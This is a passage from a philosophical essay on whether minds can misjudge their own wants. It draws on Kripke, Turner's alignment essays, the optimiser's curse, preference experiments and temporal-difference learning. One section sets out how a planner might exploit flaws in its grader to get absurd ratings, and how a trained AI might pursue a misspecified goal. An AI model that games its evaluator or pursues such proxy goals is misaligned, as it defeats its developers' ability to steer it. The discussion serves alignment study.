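If her evaluator is supposed to compare totals, her order should be A, B, C, and ranking C over A was a mistake. But it might be supposed to favour whichever job in a pair is better on more of the three criteria. A beats B on pay and security, B beats C on pay and design work, and C beats A on design work and security. Under that rule, all three ratings are correct even though they form a circle.

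The doubt here is harder to dismiss than the one in Kripke's example, because someone could easily choose between jobs by counting their advantages, whereas nobody seriously believes that people mean quus. Although we can go on trusting arithmetic without answering the sceptic, we can't assume that the engineer was adding up totals.

One answer appeals to design. A calculator that prints the wrong product has malfunctioned because its makers built it to multiply. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Lynne Rudder Baker (2009; not the Baker who wrote about verdictive judgements) argues that the norms governing artefacts are part of reality and not just "in our concepts". But as Burgess points out, no human being designed the brain, and even if a god did, we would need to know what the god intended. Burgess also denies that natural selection gives organs purposes, although it can explain why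 hearts pump blood.

Others would say that selection does give organs purposes. But the evaluator's purpose would presumably concern survival and reproduction, and the engineer makes no mistake by her own standard if she takes a job that leaves her with fewer grandchildren. A designer's intentions might show that a robot ranks flats wrongly by its makers' standard, but the constitutive theorist was looking for the evaluator's own standard. Kripke's sceptic can also ask what makes it true that the makers intended multiplication.

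Another answer is that the evaluator follows the simplest rule that roughly fits its ratings. David Lewis defended a similar idea. He held that addition is a more natural thing to intend than quaddition, which is "worse by a disjunction", and that some properties are more natural than others whatever people think of them. Kripke had objected that nobody has worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. Lewis's version avoids the second objection, but Burgess simply finds it incredible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Paul Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both properties in nature and mathematical functions.

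Simplicity doesn't clearly favour either of the engineer's rules. Comparing totals is familiar, but it requires scores on a common scale and has to treat one of the three ratings as a slip. Counting wins requires only comparisons and fits all three ratings. Even if one rule were simpler, it might still be wrong, because real wants can be complicated. A theorist who always preferred the simpler rule would dismiss every odd but genuine preference as noise.

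The answer that best suits a constitutive theorist appeals to how the agent corrects herself, which makes the standard her own. If the engineer notices the circle, says "that can't be right" and withdraws Wednesday's rating, she seems to have been trying to produce a consistent order. If she instead looks at the table and says that counting advantages is just how she compares jobs, it seems that consistency wasn't her aim.

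Kripke's sceptic will reply that corrections are just more outputs. Perhaps the engineer's rule has always been to count advantages until she notices a circle, and then to drop the latest rating. In that case Wednesday's rating was correct when she made it, and so was withdrawing it. People can also fail to catch their own mistakes. The encyclopedia describes Smith, who consistently forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If he checked his work in the same way, he would get 28 again.

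Jared Warren tries to deal with errors by considering only normal situations, in which a person is not, for example, drunk or exhausted. He proposes that someone means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of such situations. An objection in the encyclopedia is that a sober, rested person who gives the sum might still mean some other function and be getting it wrong. It is hard to see how to exclude that possibility without defining "normal" situations as ones in which she means addition. Warren's conditions still identify the ratings the engineer makes when nothing obvious is interfering, which is useful if we already know roughly what she is trying to do.

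Bringing in other people doesn't solve the problem. Wright (1984) accepts that a whole community ultimately does no better than a lone speaker at securing objective meaning, though he allows that a "thinner" notion of correctness may survive. A community might settle how to use the word "plus", but its agreement that the promotion is the best job wouldn't make the promotion the job the engineer wants.

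A less demanding notion may be enough for a theory of performance error. We could call a rating a slip if the engineer, on noticing how she arrived at it, would withdraw it and think she had got it wrong rather than changed her mind. This test distinguishes someone who forgot about the meetings from someone who never minded them, though it doesn't refute Kripke's sceptic. It also implies that an evaluator that never revisits its ratings, as may be true of a simple animal, has no standard of its own to fall short of. If such an animal ranked one food above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first, we could call its ratings inconsistent, but we couldn't call any of them a mistake.

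## Plans that score well by fooling the evaluator

Suppose the recruiter who charmed the engineer writes a brochure so clever that anyone who reads it rates the insurance job 10 out of 10, whatever the job is like. The engineer would normally rate it 2. While reading the brochure, she ranks the insurance job above both the promotion and her old job, but only because thinking about it in the brochure's words misleads her.

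The insurance job is ideal if she wants plans that she rates highly, but it is a trap if she wants what her ratings are about, such as interesting work. In that case, she would be better off if someone hid the brochure from her. Most people would call the job a trap. That seems to count against the constitutive view, which implies that she wants the job because she rates it highly.

But the constitutive view says that people want the things they rate highly, not that they want high ratings. The engineer currently gives selling insurance a 2 and can foresee that reading the brochure would lead her to sell it, so she gives reading the brochure a low rating too. A constitutive theorist can therefore explain why she avoids the brochure without supposing that she has any wants beyond her present ratings.

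The case is harder once she has read the brochure. If it gave her a false picture of the work, she made a bad forecast, which is a mistake on every view. But suppose she still forecasts the work accurately, and the brochure has only raised the score she gives it. A strict constitutive theorist then has to say that she now wants to sell insurance and isn't wrong about what she wants.

### Turner's two children

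The alignment researcher Alex Turner distinguishes wanting something from wanting a high rating for it. Turner's *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022, written with Garrett Baker) uses this distinction to criticise AI designs in which one part proposes plans, another grades them, and the first is built only to get high grades. An adversarial input is one that exploits a flaw in the grading.

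Turner imagines a mother whose son has been messing about at school. She can give him one of two motives. "Evaluation-child" wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. "Value-child" wants to work hard and behave well.

Evaluation-child chooses each day's plan by predicting how his mother would rate it. At first this means doing his schoolwork. Then he notices that she gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym teacher, because she has a crush on the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time near the teacher. As he becomes far more intelligent, he discovers stranger flaws. Perhaps his model of his mother returns a rating of ten million, instead of the usual 8 or 9, if he scribbles certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, so he does that instead. Value-child has no reason to look for such tricks,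 because scribbling symbols isn't working hard.

Interfering with whatever produces the ratings is a separate problem, and Turner's argument doesn't depend on the child doing it. The rating can even be hypothetical, such as the one Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while.

Evaluation-child knows that the symbols aren't schoolwork, and he gets exactly what he wants. The mistaken evaluator is his mother, or his model of her. To test whether a mind can be wrong about its own wants, we need a case in which the same person does the rating and the wanting.

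In a follow-up essay, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner contrasts two stories about Bill. In the first, all Bill has ever wanted is to believe that he has acquired real diamonds, so he studies neuroscience to get better at deluding himself. In the second, Bill wants diamonds, finds that his have vanished from the workshop, and tries to work out where they went. According to Turner, only the first Bill is aiming for a high rating.

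### Using a rating without aiming at it

Turner thinks people normally use ratings as the second Bill does. If Turner thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun, he uses a rating to choose, but what he wants is a fun day. He would want the rating itself only if his one goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun. We could tell the difference by offering him a pill that makes every plan sound hilarious, because someone who wants a fun day has no reason to take it before choosing.

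Turner also tells a story, which he calls speculative, about value-child's day at school. When the boy's friends start talking about the video game Fortnite, the boy predicts that he will daydream in his maths class if he stays, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He never asks how highly he will rate his day. The story makes it plausible that an agent can plan without aiming at its own ratings, though it isn't evidence that people's minds work this way.

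One commenter made a similar point in terms of valence, the automatic rating in Byrnes's model. The commenter distinguished the claim that people do whatever has positive valence from the claim that they think about how to get positive valence and then do that. The second claim fits hedonists but not everyone. A constitutive theorist about the automatic process needs only the first, so she can agree with Turner that people don't aim at their ratings and still hold that the ratings determine what they want.

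Turner admits that value-child can be fooled. A correspondent suggested that the boy might read some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would make him more hard-working, ask a friend to operate, and die. Turner agrees that this would be an error of overrating, but says that value-child wouldn't have been looking for such an error. A constitutive theorist can accept the example too, because the boy's mistake was predicting that he would survive.

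### When the want itself is off target

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied to Turner in the comments that a direct want can also be wrong. The mother has to instil the want somehow, and she might end up with "almost-value-child", who wants to do difficult things that require hard work. He enrols in harder and harder courses, and his grades keep getting worse.

Shah gave similar examples about diamonds. If trainers reward an AI system for producing pictures of diamonds that they mistake for real ones, they may teach it to want the pictures. Or they might reward it for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", which does lead to diamonds during training, but later the system fills the universe with clear quartz. In Shah's view, a powerful search will find the gap between what the makers meant and what the system pursues, whether it pursues a grade or an object.

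Turner answered that wants don't have to be exactly right. Someone who cares a little more about grades and someone who cares a little more about learning will probably both do well at school. Turner expects that a fanatic for pink diamonds and a fanatic for white ones would both make diamonds, however intelligent they became. But an evaluator whose ratings are the goal has to be right about every plan the agent can think of. In a disclaimer to a later essay, Turner claims that wanting the thing itself is a natural way to get good behaviour, unlike wanting a high grade for it. He denies that he is simply assuming the AI has good values.

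Turner is right that the two agents have different incentives. Evaluation-child gains by finding flaws in his mother's judgement, whereas the system that makes quartz gains nothing by finding flaws in its own. But the people who wanted diamonds still get quartz. Thought experiments about children don't settle the practical question of whether it is easier to instil an accurate want or to build an evaluator that nobody can fool.

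Shah replies that the system that fills the universe with quartz isn't wrong about what it wants. It wants quartz, and its makers made the mistake. He says the same of the first Bill, whose wish to believe that he has diamonds seems to Shah a perfectly coherent goal. We can call it a mistake only if someone else meant Bill to want diamonds.

Shah goes further and sees no sense in asking whether an agent's ratings or values are in error if the agent never thinks about them, because there is nothing to measure them against. If it does think about them, it can try to avoid errors whichever kind of goal it has. The first Bill might hesitate to put electrodes in his brain, in case the person who ended up feeling proud of the diamonds wasn't really him. An agent that wants diamonds might think of a manufacturing process that saves energy but leaves impurities. It isn't sure how impure a stone can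 be and still count as a diamond, so it studies the concept before going ahead.

A detective theorist could say that this agent is finding out what it has wanted all along. But if its desire was never precise enough to cover impure stones, the agent is deciding whether they count, like Baker's judge ruling on skateboards. In that case, its earlier ratings of impure stones were neither right nor wrong.

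### Trusting the score but not the forecast

Another commenter suggested dividing the evaluator into what amounts to a forecast, *f*, and a score, *s*. An agent could then treat its scores as correct by definition and still guard against plans that mislead it about what will happen. If *o(p)* is the outcome that plan *p* would actually have, this agent wants *s(o(p))* to be high. It uses its rating of the plan, *s(f(p))*, only as an estimate of *s(o(p))*.

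Suppose an agent forecasts an outcome for plan A that scores 9, but the actual outcome would score 2. For plan B, the forecast and actual outcomes both score 6. An agent that wants a high forecast score, *s(f(p))*, chooses A and doesn't want its forecast corrected, because that would lower the score. An agent that wants a high actual score, *s(o(p))*, may also choose A by mistake, but it has a reason to check its forecast first and would switch to B if it learned the truth.

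This gives a constitutive theorist a good answer to most cases of fooled evaluators. The score determines what the agent wants, and a plan is a trap if its actual outcome would score much worse than the forecast one. Value-child's operation was a trap because he would give his own death a low score. The first Bill's delusion isn't a trap if he foresees it accurately and gives it the highest score.

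The brochure that changes only the engineer's score is still a problem, because "correct by definition" could refer to her score before or after she reads it. One suggestion in the comments was to compare foresight with hindsight. For example, someone convinces you that you will like coffee, but when you try it, it tastes disgusting. But if the brochure's effect never wears off, the engineer will still give the insurance job a 10 after she has taken it.

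Another suggestion was that an agent is loyal to an idealised scoring function, which its present evaluator is meant to approximate. On this version of the endorsement view, the brochure is a trap if good reflection would bring her score back down to 2. A commenter objected that he didn't know what his own ideal function was, and asked what he was supposed to have been doing before he read about the idea in a blog. His simpler reason for thinking he could be fooled was that he had rated things highly, done them and regretted it. Regret is good evidence that something went wrong, but it doesn't show whether the forecast or the score was at fault.

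### The optimiser's curse

A search can favour overrated plans even if nobody tries to fool the evaluator. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, get less value than they estimated, even if their estimates are unbiased.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *c* be the option with the highest estimate and *b* the option that is truly best. If *V* is an option's estimated value and *μ* its true value, then:

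*V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)*

The first step holds because *b* is worth at least as much as *c*, and the second because *c* has the highest estimate. The last quantity is zero on average because the estimates are unbiased, so the first quantity, the disappointment, can't be negative on average.

Suppose each plan's true worth is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plan's rating is its true worth plus noise, which is an independent draw from the same distribution. The variances add, so ratings have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

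The highest of 10 standard normal draws averages about 1.54. Ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the best-rated of 10 plans has an average rating of 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2. Because worth and noise vary equally, on average half of any rating is worth and half is noise. The highest of 1,000 draws averages about 3.24, and the same calculation gives the second row.

| Plans considered | Average rating of the best-rated plan | Its average worth |
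|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The wider search leads to more disappointment, but it also finds a better plan. Turner's warning about extreme searches therefore depends on a different kind of error. Suppose one plan in a million contains something like the blackboard symbols, which give it a rating of ten million although it is worth nothing. Someone who considers 1,000 plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan, but someone who considers ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it, so she would have done better to stop earlier. Turner accepts that the curse is mild in everyday life. If he is choosing between three research projects, he may sometimes make a serious mistake, but he doesn't expect it to be fatal.

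The curse is also weaker when the options differ in true value. With three options of equal worth and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. If they are worth −1, 0 and 1, it falls to 0.54. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* changed the second figure from 0.22 after a reader noticed an error in their simulation.

Their remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and to move noisier estimates further. In the worked example, this halves every rating, so the same plan still comes first. The remedy can change the order when some ratings are noisier than others. The blogger titotal explains in *The best cause will disappoint you* that one charitable project can appear to beat another just because its estimate is more uncertain.

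A reader of Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled accurately. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels can be off by up to 19 in either direction, and one of these boxes is labeled 60. Someone who goes by the labels picks that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

To apply the remedy, we need to know how worth and noise are distributed, and Ben-Haim asks where those distributions would come from. This is a particular problem for wants, because to correct the engineer's ratings we would need information about how much she wants things, and that information couldn't come from her ratings alone.

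For the same reason, the curse is not an argument against the constitutive view. The calculation added noise to each plan's worth to get its rating, so it already assumed that worth and rating were different things. If a plan's worth to an agent is how much the agent wants it, and the rating determines how much the agent wants it, then the noise is zero for every plan. The best-rated of 1,000 plans would then be worth its full rating of 4.6, and the agent would not be disappointed.

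A detective theorist can take "worth" to mean the strength of a separate want, and an endorsement theorist can take it to mean the rating the agent would give after reflection. Smith and Winkler meant the value that an analysis would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. In a footnote, they mention the objection that this value shouldn't be called "true" because it is subjective and depends on what the decision maker knows. A constitutive theorist can accept this definition and attribute the noise to bad forecasts and slips. The curse counts against her view only if the noise remains with perfect forecasts and no slips.

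## Experiments on how well people know their own wants

In experiments, people have chosen things they soon stopped liking, explained choices they never made, and named prices that depended on an irrelevant number. A constitutive theorist can often accept such results without admitting that anyone misjudged what they wanted. She can say that people made a bad forecast, that their wants changed between two measurements, or that they had no settled want until the experimenter asked. A result counts against her view only if none of these explanations fits it well.

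### Wanting as a forecast

Gilbert and Wilson (2006), in *Miswanting*, define wanting as a prediction of liking. On their view, someone who says "I want a doughnut" means roughly that she could be feeling better and thinks fried dough will help. Because such predictions can be mistaken, people can want the wrong things. For example, someone orders a cheeseburger, gets one that looks and smells as cheeseburgers always do, and has no interest in eating it.

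The diner was right about the cheeseburger but wrong about how she would feel. Gilbert and Wilson define a want as a forecast, so by their definition her want was mistaken. A constitutive theorist can instead say that she, like Marcus's diner, wanted the food when she ordered it but no longer wanted it when it came. We would need something like the pleasure theory to call this an error about wants.

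People make such forecasts badly. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), they often overestimate how much a future event will affect their happiness. One reason is that they imagine the wrong thing. To judge how happy a blind person is, people tend to imagine going blind themselves, which is very different from having lived with blindness for years. They also overestimate how much they will think about an event after it happens. The engineer may picture the day she gets the promotion and forget the hundreds of later days when she will mostly be thinking about other things.

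None of this shows that people score outcomes wrongly. To test that, an experimenter needs an outcome people already know well, so that they have little left to predict.

### Prices from an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec ran experiments first with ordinary products and then with an unpleasant noise. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student said whether she would buy each item for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then stated the most she would pay. The students knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth were willing to pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

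The students may have been unsure what keyboards cost, but the noise, a high-pitched scream played over headphones, had no market price. The 132 participants heard 30 seconds of it before valuing it. Some first considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. All then stated the smallest payment they would accept for hearing the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was 40 cents after the low number and 60 cents after the high one. The gap didn't close over nine rounds, even though people could hear the noise again along the way.

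In other ways the answers were orderly. People asked for more money to hear longer noises, and over 95% of the business students valued the keyboard above a trackball. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices but no particular price in mind. Their first answer then serves as a precedent. In a later experiment, 44 students considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order, each for a different noise. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three amounts, but the students who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents and those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45.

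A constitutive theorist can easily explain this result. The students had no settled price until someone asked, so they constructed their preferences as they answered and had no existing preference to misreport. Many detective theorists would agree, since people can fail to detect a preference only if they already have it.

In an experiment with 90 students, those with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 on average to hear longer noises, while those with low numbers asked for $3.55. The students also ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk, and their social security numbers had no detectable effect on this ranking. They seem to have known roughly how bad the noise was compared with other nuisances, but not how much money would make up for it. If the engineer is like them, we should trust her ranking of two jobs more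 than any number she attaches to either.

On the endorsement view, the arbitrary prices were probably mistakes. A student who learned that her $56 price came from her social security number might well want to withdraw it, though the experiments didn't test this.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, reran the first noise experiment. Their high number raised prices by about 29%, roughly half the original effect, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.253). They also urge caution about first findings in general, because the rate of false positives depends on a study's p-value, its statistical power and how many researchers are exploring the same question.

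*Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, Data Colada, 2013) replied that the new experiment was too imprecise to count as a failure. Its estimate was 0.26 standard deviations, against 0.94 in the original, but the data were compatible with an effect as large as 0.64. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, so a low number had little room to push them down. Uri gets the social security result every year in his class, and another team reproduced it with real decisions.

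Uri and colleagues also checked the p-values in the original paper and concluded that selective reporting was unlikely to explain them. That check assumes the data are genuine, which has since been questioned for another of Ariely's papers, a 2002 study of deadlines. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026) describes what the bloggers regard as signs of tampering or fabrication in that study, and Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* reports its subsequent retraction. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledges serious anomalies in the data and says that the surviving records can't explain them. The deadlines study used different data, so its retraction doesn't show that anything is wrong with the experiments on prices, but it is a reason to rely more on the independent replications than on the large effects in the original paper.

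### How choosing changes liking

Sometimes people seem to have a preference already, and choosing changes it. In the free-choice experiment, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two of them, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. The standard explanation is that giving up something attractive causes psychological tension, which people relieve by thinking better of what they chose.

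A constitutive theorist can say that the want changed and that both ratings were right when people gave them. But M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the ratings would move apart even if choosing did not change what people wanted.

Suppose a woman's stable liking for poster A is 7 and her liking for poster B is 5. Ratings are noisy, and on Monday she happens to rate both at 6. She then chooses between them and has an 80% chance of picking A, the one she likes more. On Tuesday her ratings are accurate. The chosen poster is 2 points ahead if she picked A and 2 points behind if she picked B, so on average it is ahead by:

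*0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2*

Monday's ratings showed a gap of zero because they missed a difference that choosing then revealed. This makes it look as if choosing created the gap of 1.2 points.

Like the optimiser's curse, this explanation assumes that ratings can differ from wants. A constitutive theorist can therefore use it only if she counts the noise as a performance error. Either way, the artefact gives her less reason to say the woman's wants changed.

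One remedy is to have a comparison group give both sets of ratings before choosing, since a choice can't affect ratings already given. Another is to make the choice uninformative. If chance decides which poster the woman gets, she is equally likely to get A or B, so the expected gap in the example is zero. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a 2013 methodological review, describes experiments that used this idea. Four-year-olds chose between objects without knowing what they were, and capuchin monkeys seemed to choose an object that the experimenter had in fact assigned. But the review notes that other shortcomings make these results hard to interpret.

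*I Choose, Therefore I Like* reports experiments in which people chose blindly between two faces they had liked equally. In one, the 22 participants learned, before rating the faces again, that their choices had been random. Even so, they liked the "chosen" faces more than before, while their ratings of the others didn't change significantly. The sample is small, but Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply, because the choices carried no information about what people already liked.

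For the constitutive theorist, this is just a new want with an odd cause. It is more awkward for an endorsement theorist, who thinks a want is mistaken if the person would drop it on learning where it came from. These people knew where their preference came from and still had it, at least for the moment, so the endorsement theorist would have to say that they hadn't yet thought about it enough.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

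In the free-choice experiments, people at least know which item they picked. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over a photograph and asked people why they had chosen it. For three of these pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had rejected.

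Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps as they happened, and at most 26% when counting those they picked out in interviews afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked very different, but noticed somewhat more when they had unlimited time to choose. In a later experiment with jam and tea, people noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

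People explained choices they hadn't made as confidently and in as much detail as choices they had. Some mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde, which can't have been reasons for the original choice. Johansson and colleagues call the effect "choice blindness". Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap, so they also overestimated how closely they tracked their own choices.

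It is less clear that anyone was wrong about a want. A man who picks one face and then praises the other has a false belief about which face he picked, and probably about why. But he may have come to like the other face more once he believed he had chosen it. In a 2014 follow-up, Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose again between the same faces. After a swap, people were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected. Chen and Risen's artefact can't explain this, because it would make people seem to favour the face they picked the first time. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, likewise cite evidence that people's preference for the swapped-in option rises within seconds.

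Memory may account for part of the shift. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people filled in a questionnaire and then saw their answers, some of which the researchers had altered. When people didn't notice an alteration, their memory of their answer later shifted towards the false one 68% of the time. They misremembered only 19% of the unaltered answers. Someone who remembers preferring the second face may choose it again to be consistent, whether or not she finds it more attractive.

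A constitutive theorist can say that the want changed, or that it was too weak to count as settled. The first reply fits badly with some participants in the 2005 experiment, who accepted the swapped photograph as their choice but gave reasons that were true only of the original, such as a smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI-written texts, the kind of judgement that developers use to train AI systems, and 39 of them missed all four swaps. Some participants again gave reasons that fitted the text they had first picked. Pupil measurements mentioned in the paper suggest that some people who don't report a swap may be aware of it at some level.

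These people's original preference seems to have survived while they sincerely pointed to the wrong option as the one they preferred. That is hard to reconcile with the view that a person's judging that she prefers something makes it true that she does. It is compatible with the view that wants are the automatic ranking, because that ranking may not have changed. A defender of the judgement view can also reply that the participant still prefers the smiling woman and mistakenly thinks the photograph shows that woman. To rule that out, an experimenter would need to measure what the participant wanted as she spoke, without asking her.

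The stakes were also low. People rarely have reason to remember which of two strangers they found slightly more attractive, and Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most participants would have caught the swaps at once if told to look for them. The engineer has more at stake, and she would notice if she accepted the promotion and her employer gave her the job selling insurance instead.

### A preference that seemed to come back

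The best evidence against the constitutive view would be a want that persists even when the person's own rating conflicts with it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, may have found one. They showed 43 female students five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including one of a cat on a rope, captioned "Gimme a Break". About half of the women first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters and were unexpectedly offered one to take home, which they chose while nobody was watching.

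Of the women who hadn't written about the posters, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who had analysed their reasons. About 25 days later, an experimenter phoned to ask, among other things, whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and how much they liked it. The women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied, although both groups had liked their choices equally on the day.

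Wilson and colleagues think it is easier to say what is good about a humorous cat poster than about a Monet. The women in the first group gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and their ratings closely matched the attitudes their reasons implied. Over the next few weeks, the reasons faded and the women returned to their usual way of seeing posters.

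A bad forecast explains this result less naturally than it explained the cheeseburger. The posters were in plain view, and both groups had the same information about them. The women could still have mispredicted how they would feel about a poster after three weeks with it on the wall, but then we would have to explain why writing down reasons made their predictions worse.

The constitutive theorist will probably say that the women wanted the cat poster that day and later stopped wanting it. This is consistent, but if writing about posters changed their wants and those wants later returned to what they would have been anyway, something steady must have brought them back. A detective theorist would call that steady thing the want, and the rating on the day a mistake about it. The constitutive theorist could call it a tendency to form certain wants, but then the tendency explains much of what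 we expected wants to explain, such as why a woman would generally rather live with a Monet. If the constitutive theorist instead identifies the want with the woman's ranking over many occasions, they concede, as before, that a single rating can be wrong.

But the evidence for the drift is thin. Nobody asked the women what they thought of the posters before they wrote their reasons, so Wilson and colleagues had to infer their "original" preference from the women who gave no reasons. Only eight of the women who gave reasons chose a humorous poster, and the experimenter reached just six of them by phone. The women who gave reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied than those who took one without giving reasons (−0.10 against 0.23 on a standardised scale), though on Wilson's explanation they had no obvious cause for regret. Comparisons this small can't establish much, especially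 since the women chose their posters and weren't randomly assigned them, and Wilson and colleagues say their explanation needs more direct testing.

The result is also uncomfortable for endorsement theorists, because people later liked the more reflective choice less. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had already found that students who analysed their reactions to strawberry jams agreed less with experts than students who didn't. The poster result is harder to dismiss, because those students were less satisfied with their own choices, whereas people can reasonably disagree with experts about jam.

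An endorsement theorist can reply that listing reasons is a poor way to reflect. The effect seemed stronger among women who had taken few art courses, and other studies found that people who attend to their feelings without explaining them don't change their attitudes in the same way. Repeating the analysis didn't help in another experiment, where analysing reasons on four separate occasions changed people's attitudes about as much as doing it once. So anyone who asks what the engineer would endorse on reflection has to say what kind of reflection they mean, and writing a list of pros and cons may be the wrong kind.

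### Wanting without liking

The poster study used how much the women liked their posters as evidence of what they had wanted. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades showing that wanting and liking can occur separately. He measures liking in rats by their facial expressions. Like human babies, rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one.

In experiments published in 1989, Berridge and colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips normally when sugar touched their tongues. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated rats' brains with an electrical current that made them eat eagerly, but the rats' faces showed no more pleasure in the taste than before.

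In a 2020 experiment, Berridge's laboratory used light to activate part of the amygdala whenever a rat came across a metal rod that gave it an electric shock. Some rats kept returning to the rod and touching it. They probably didn't expect to enjoy it, since the rod had already hurt them. Work on salt-deprived rats also suggests that an animal can want something before learning that it tastes good.

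Berridge usually puts this kind of "wanting" in quotation marks. He means an automatic process that makes things attractive and drives the animal towards them, with or without conscious desire. He and Terry Robinson argue that drugs can make the process oversensitive, so an addict craves a drug more and more without enjoying it any more than before.

These results count against Gilbert and Wilson's definition as a general account of wanting, because an animal can pursue something without predicting that it will like it. They also count against the crude pleasure theory, which implies that the rats didn't want the rod. But a constitutive theorist about the automatic process can say that the rats wanted the rod and didn't like it, just as Heathwood might say that they had a behavioural desire without any attraction.

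Berridge's work makes the case of the engineer with the perfect forecast more realistic. An addict is in much the same position if she knows from long experience that the next dose will bring no pleasure but is still drawn to it. But brain experiments can't show that her evaluator is supposed to track what she will enjoy, so they can't show that it has made a mistake.

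## Errors in learned value estimates

The designers of a reinforcement-learning agent can say what its evaluator is supposed to track, which nobody could do for the addict. The agent receives a number, the reward signal, after each step and learns by trial and error to maximize the total over time. Many agents also learn to predict how much reward is coming. These predictions rate situations as better or worse, and they can be false.

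In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas uses the example of a cup of coffee to distinguish reward from expected value. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has a high expected value because it leads to the coffee.

The total reward from some point on is the return. Later rewards usually count for less:

*G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …*

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. The true value of a state *s* is the expected return, the average return the agent would get from *s* onwards, given how it chooses its actions. The agent doesn't know this average, so it stores an estimate, *V(s)*.

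It could improve the estimate by waiting to see what return it gets. Temporal-difference learning is quicker, and Haas explains it with an example from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday she gives 60%. She can already lower Monday's figure, without waiting for Saturday. The agent does the same whenever it moves from a state *s* to a state *s′* and receives a reward *r*:

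*V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]*

The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the old estimate and a newer one that includes the reward just received. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of the gap that the agent closes with each update.

Suppose an agent always hears a sound before getting food, which gives a reward of 1. The episode ends with the food, so *V(s′)* is 0. If α is 0.1 and *V* for the sound starts at 0, the first trial raises the estimate to 0.1 and the second to 0.19. After *n* trials it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.65 after 10. If the food then becomes worthless, the true value of the sound drops to 0 at once, but the estimate stays at about 0.65 until the agent hears the sound again and gets no reward. After 10 such trials it is still about 0.23.

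The estimate was too low while the food was good and too high afterwards. It was wrong because it differed from the return it was meant to predict, so we can call it an error without appealing to a wiser adviser or a hidden want.

If we separate forecasts from scores, this looks like a bad forecast, because rewards are the scores and the value estimate predicts future rewards. A constitutive theorist could say that the agent wants whatever gets a high reward, and that its mistake is like the engineer's mistake about what a department head does all day. But this agent never predicts food. It stores a single number for the sound, so we can't give it an accurate description of the outcome and see whether its rating changes, as we did with the engineer.

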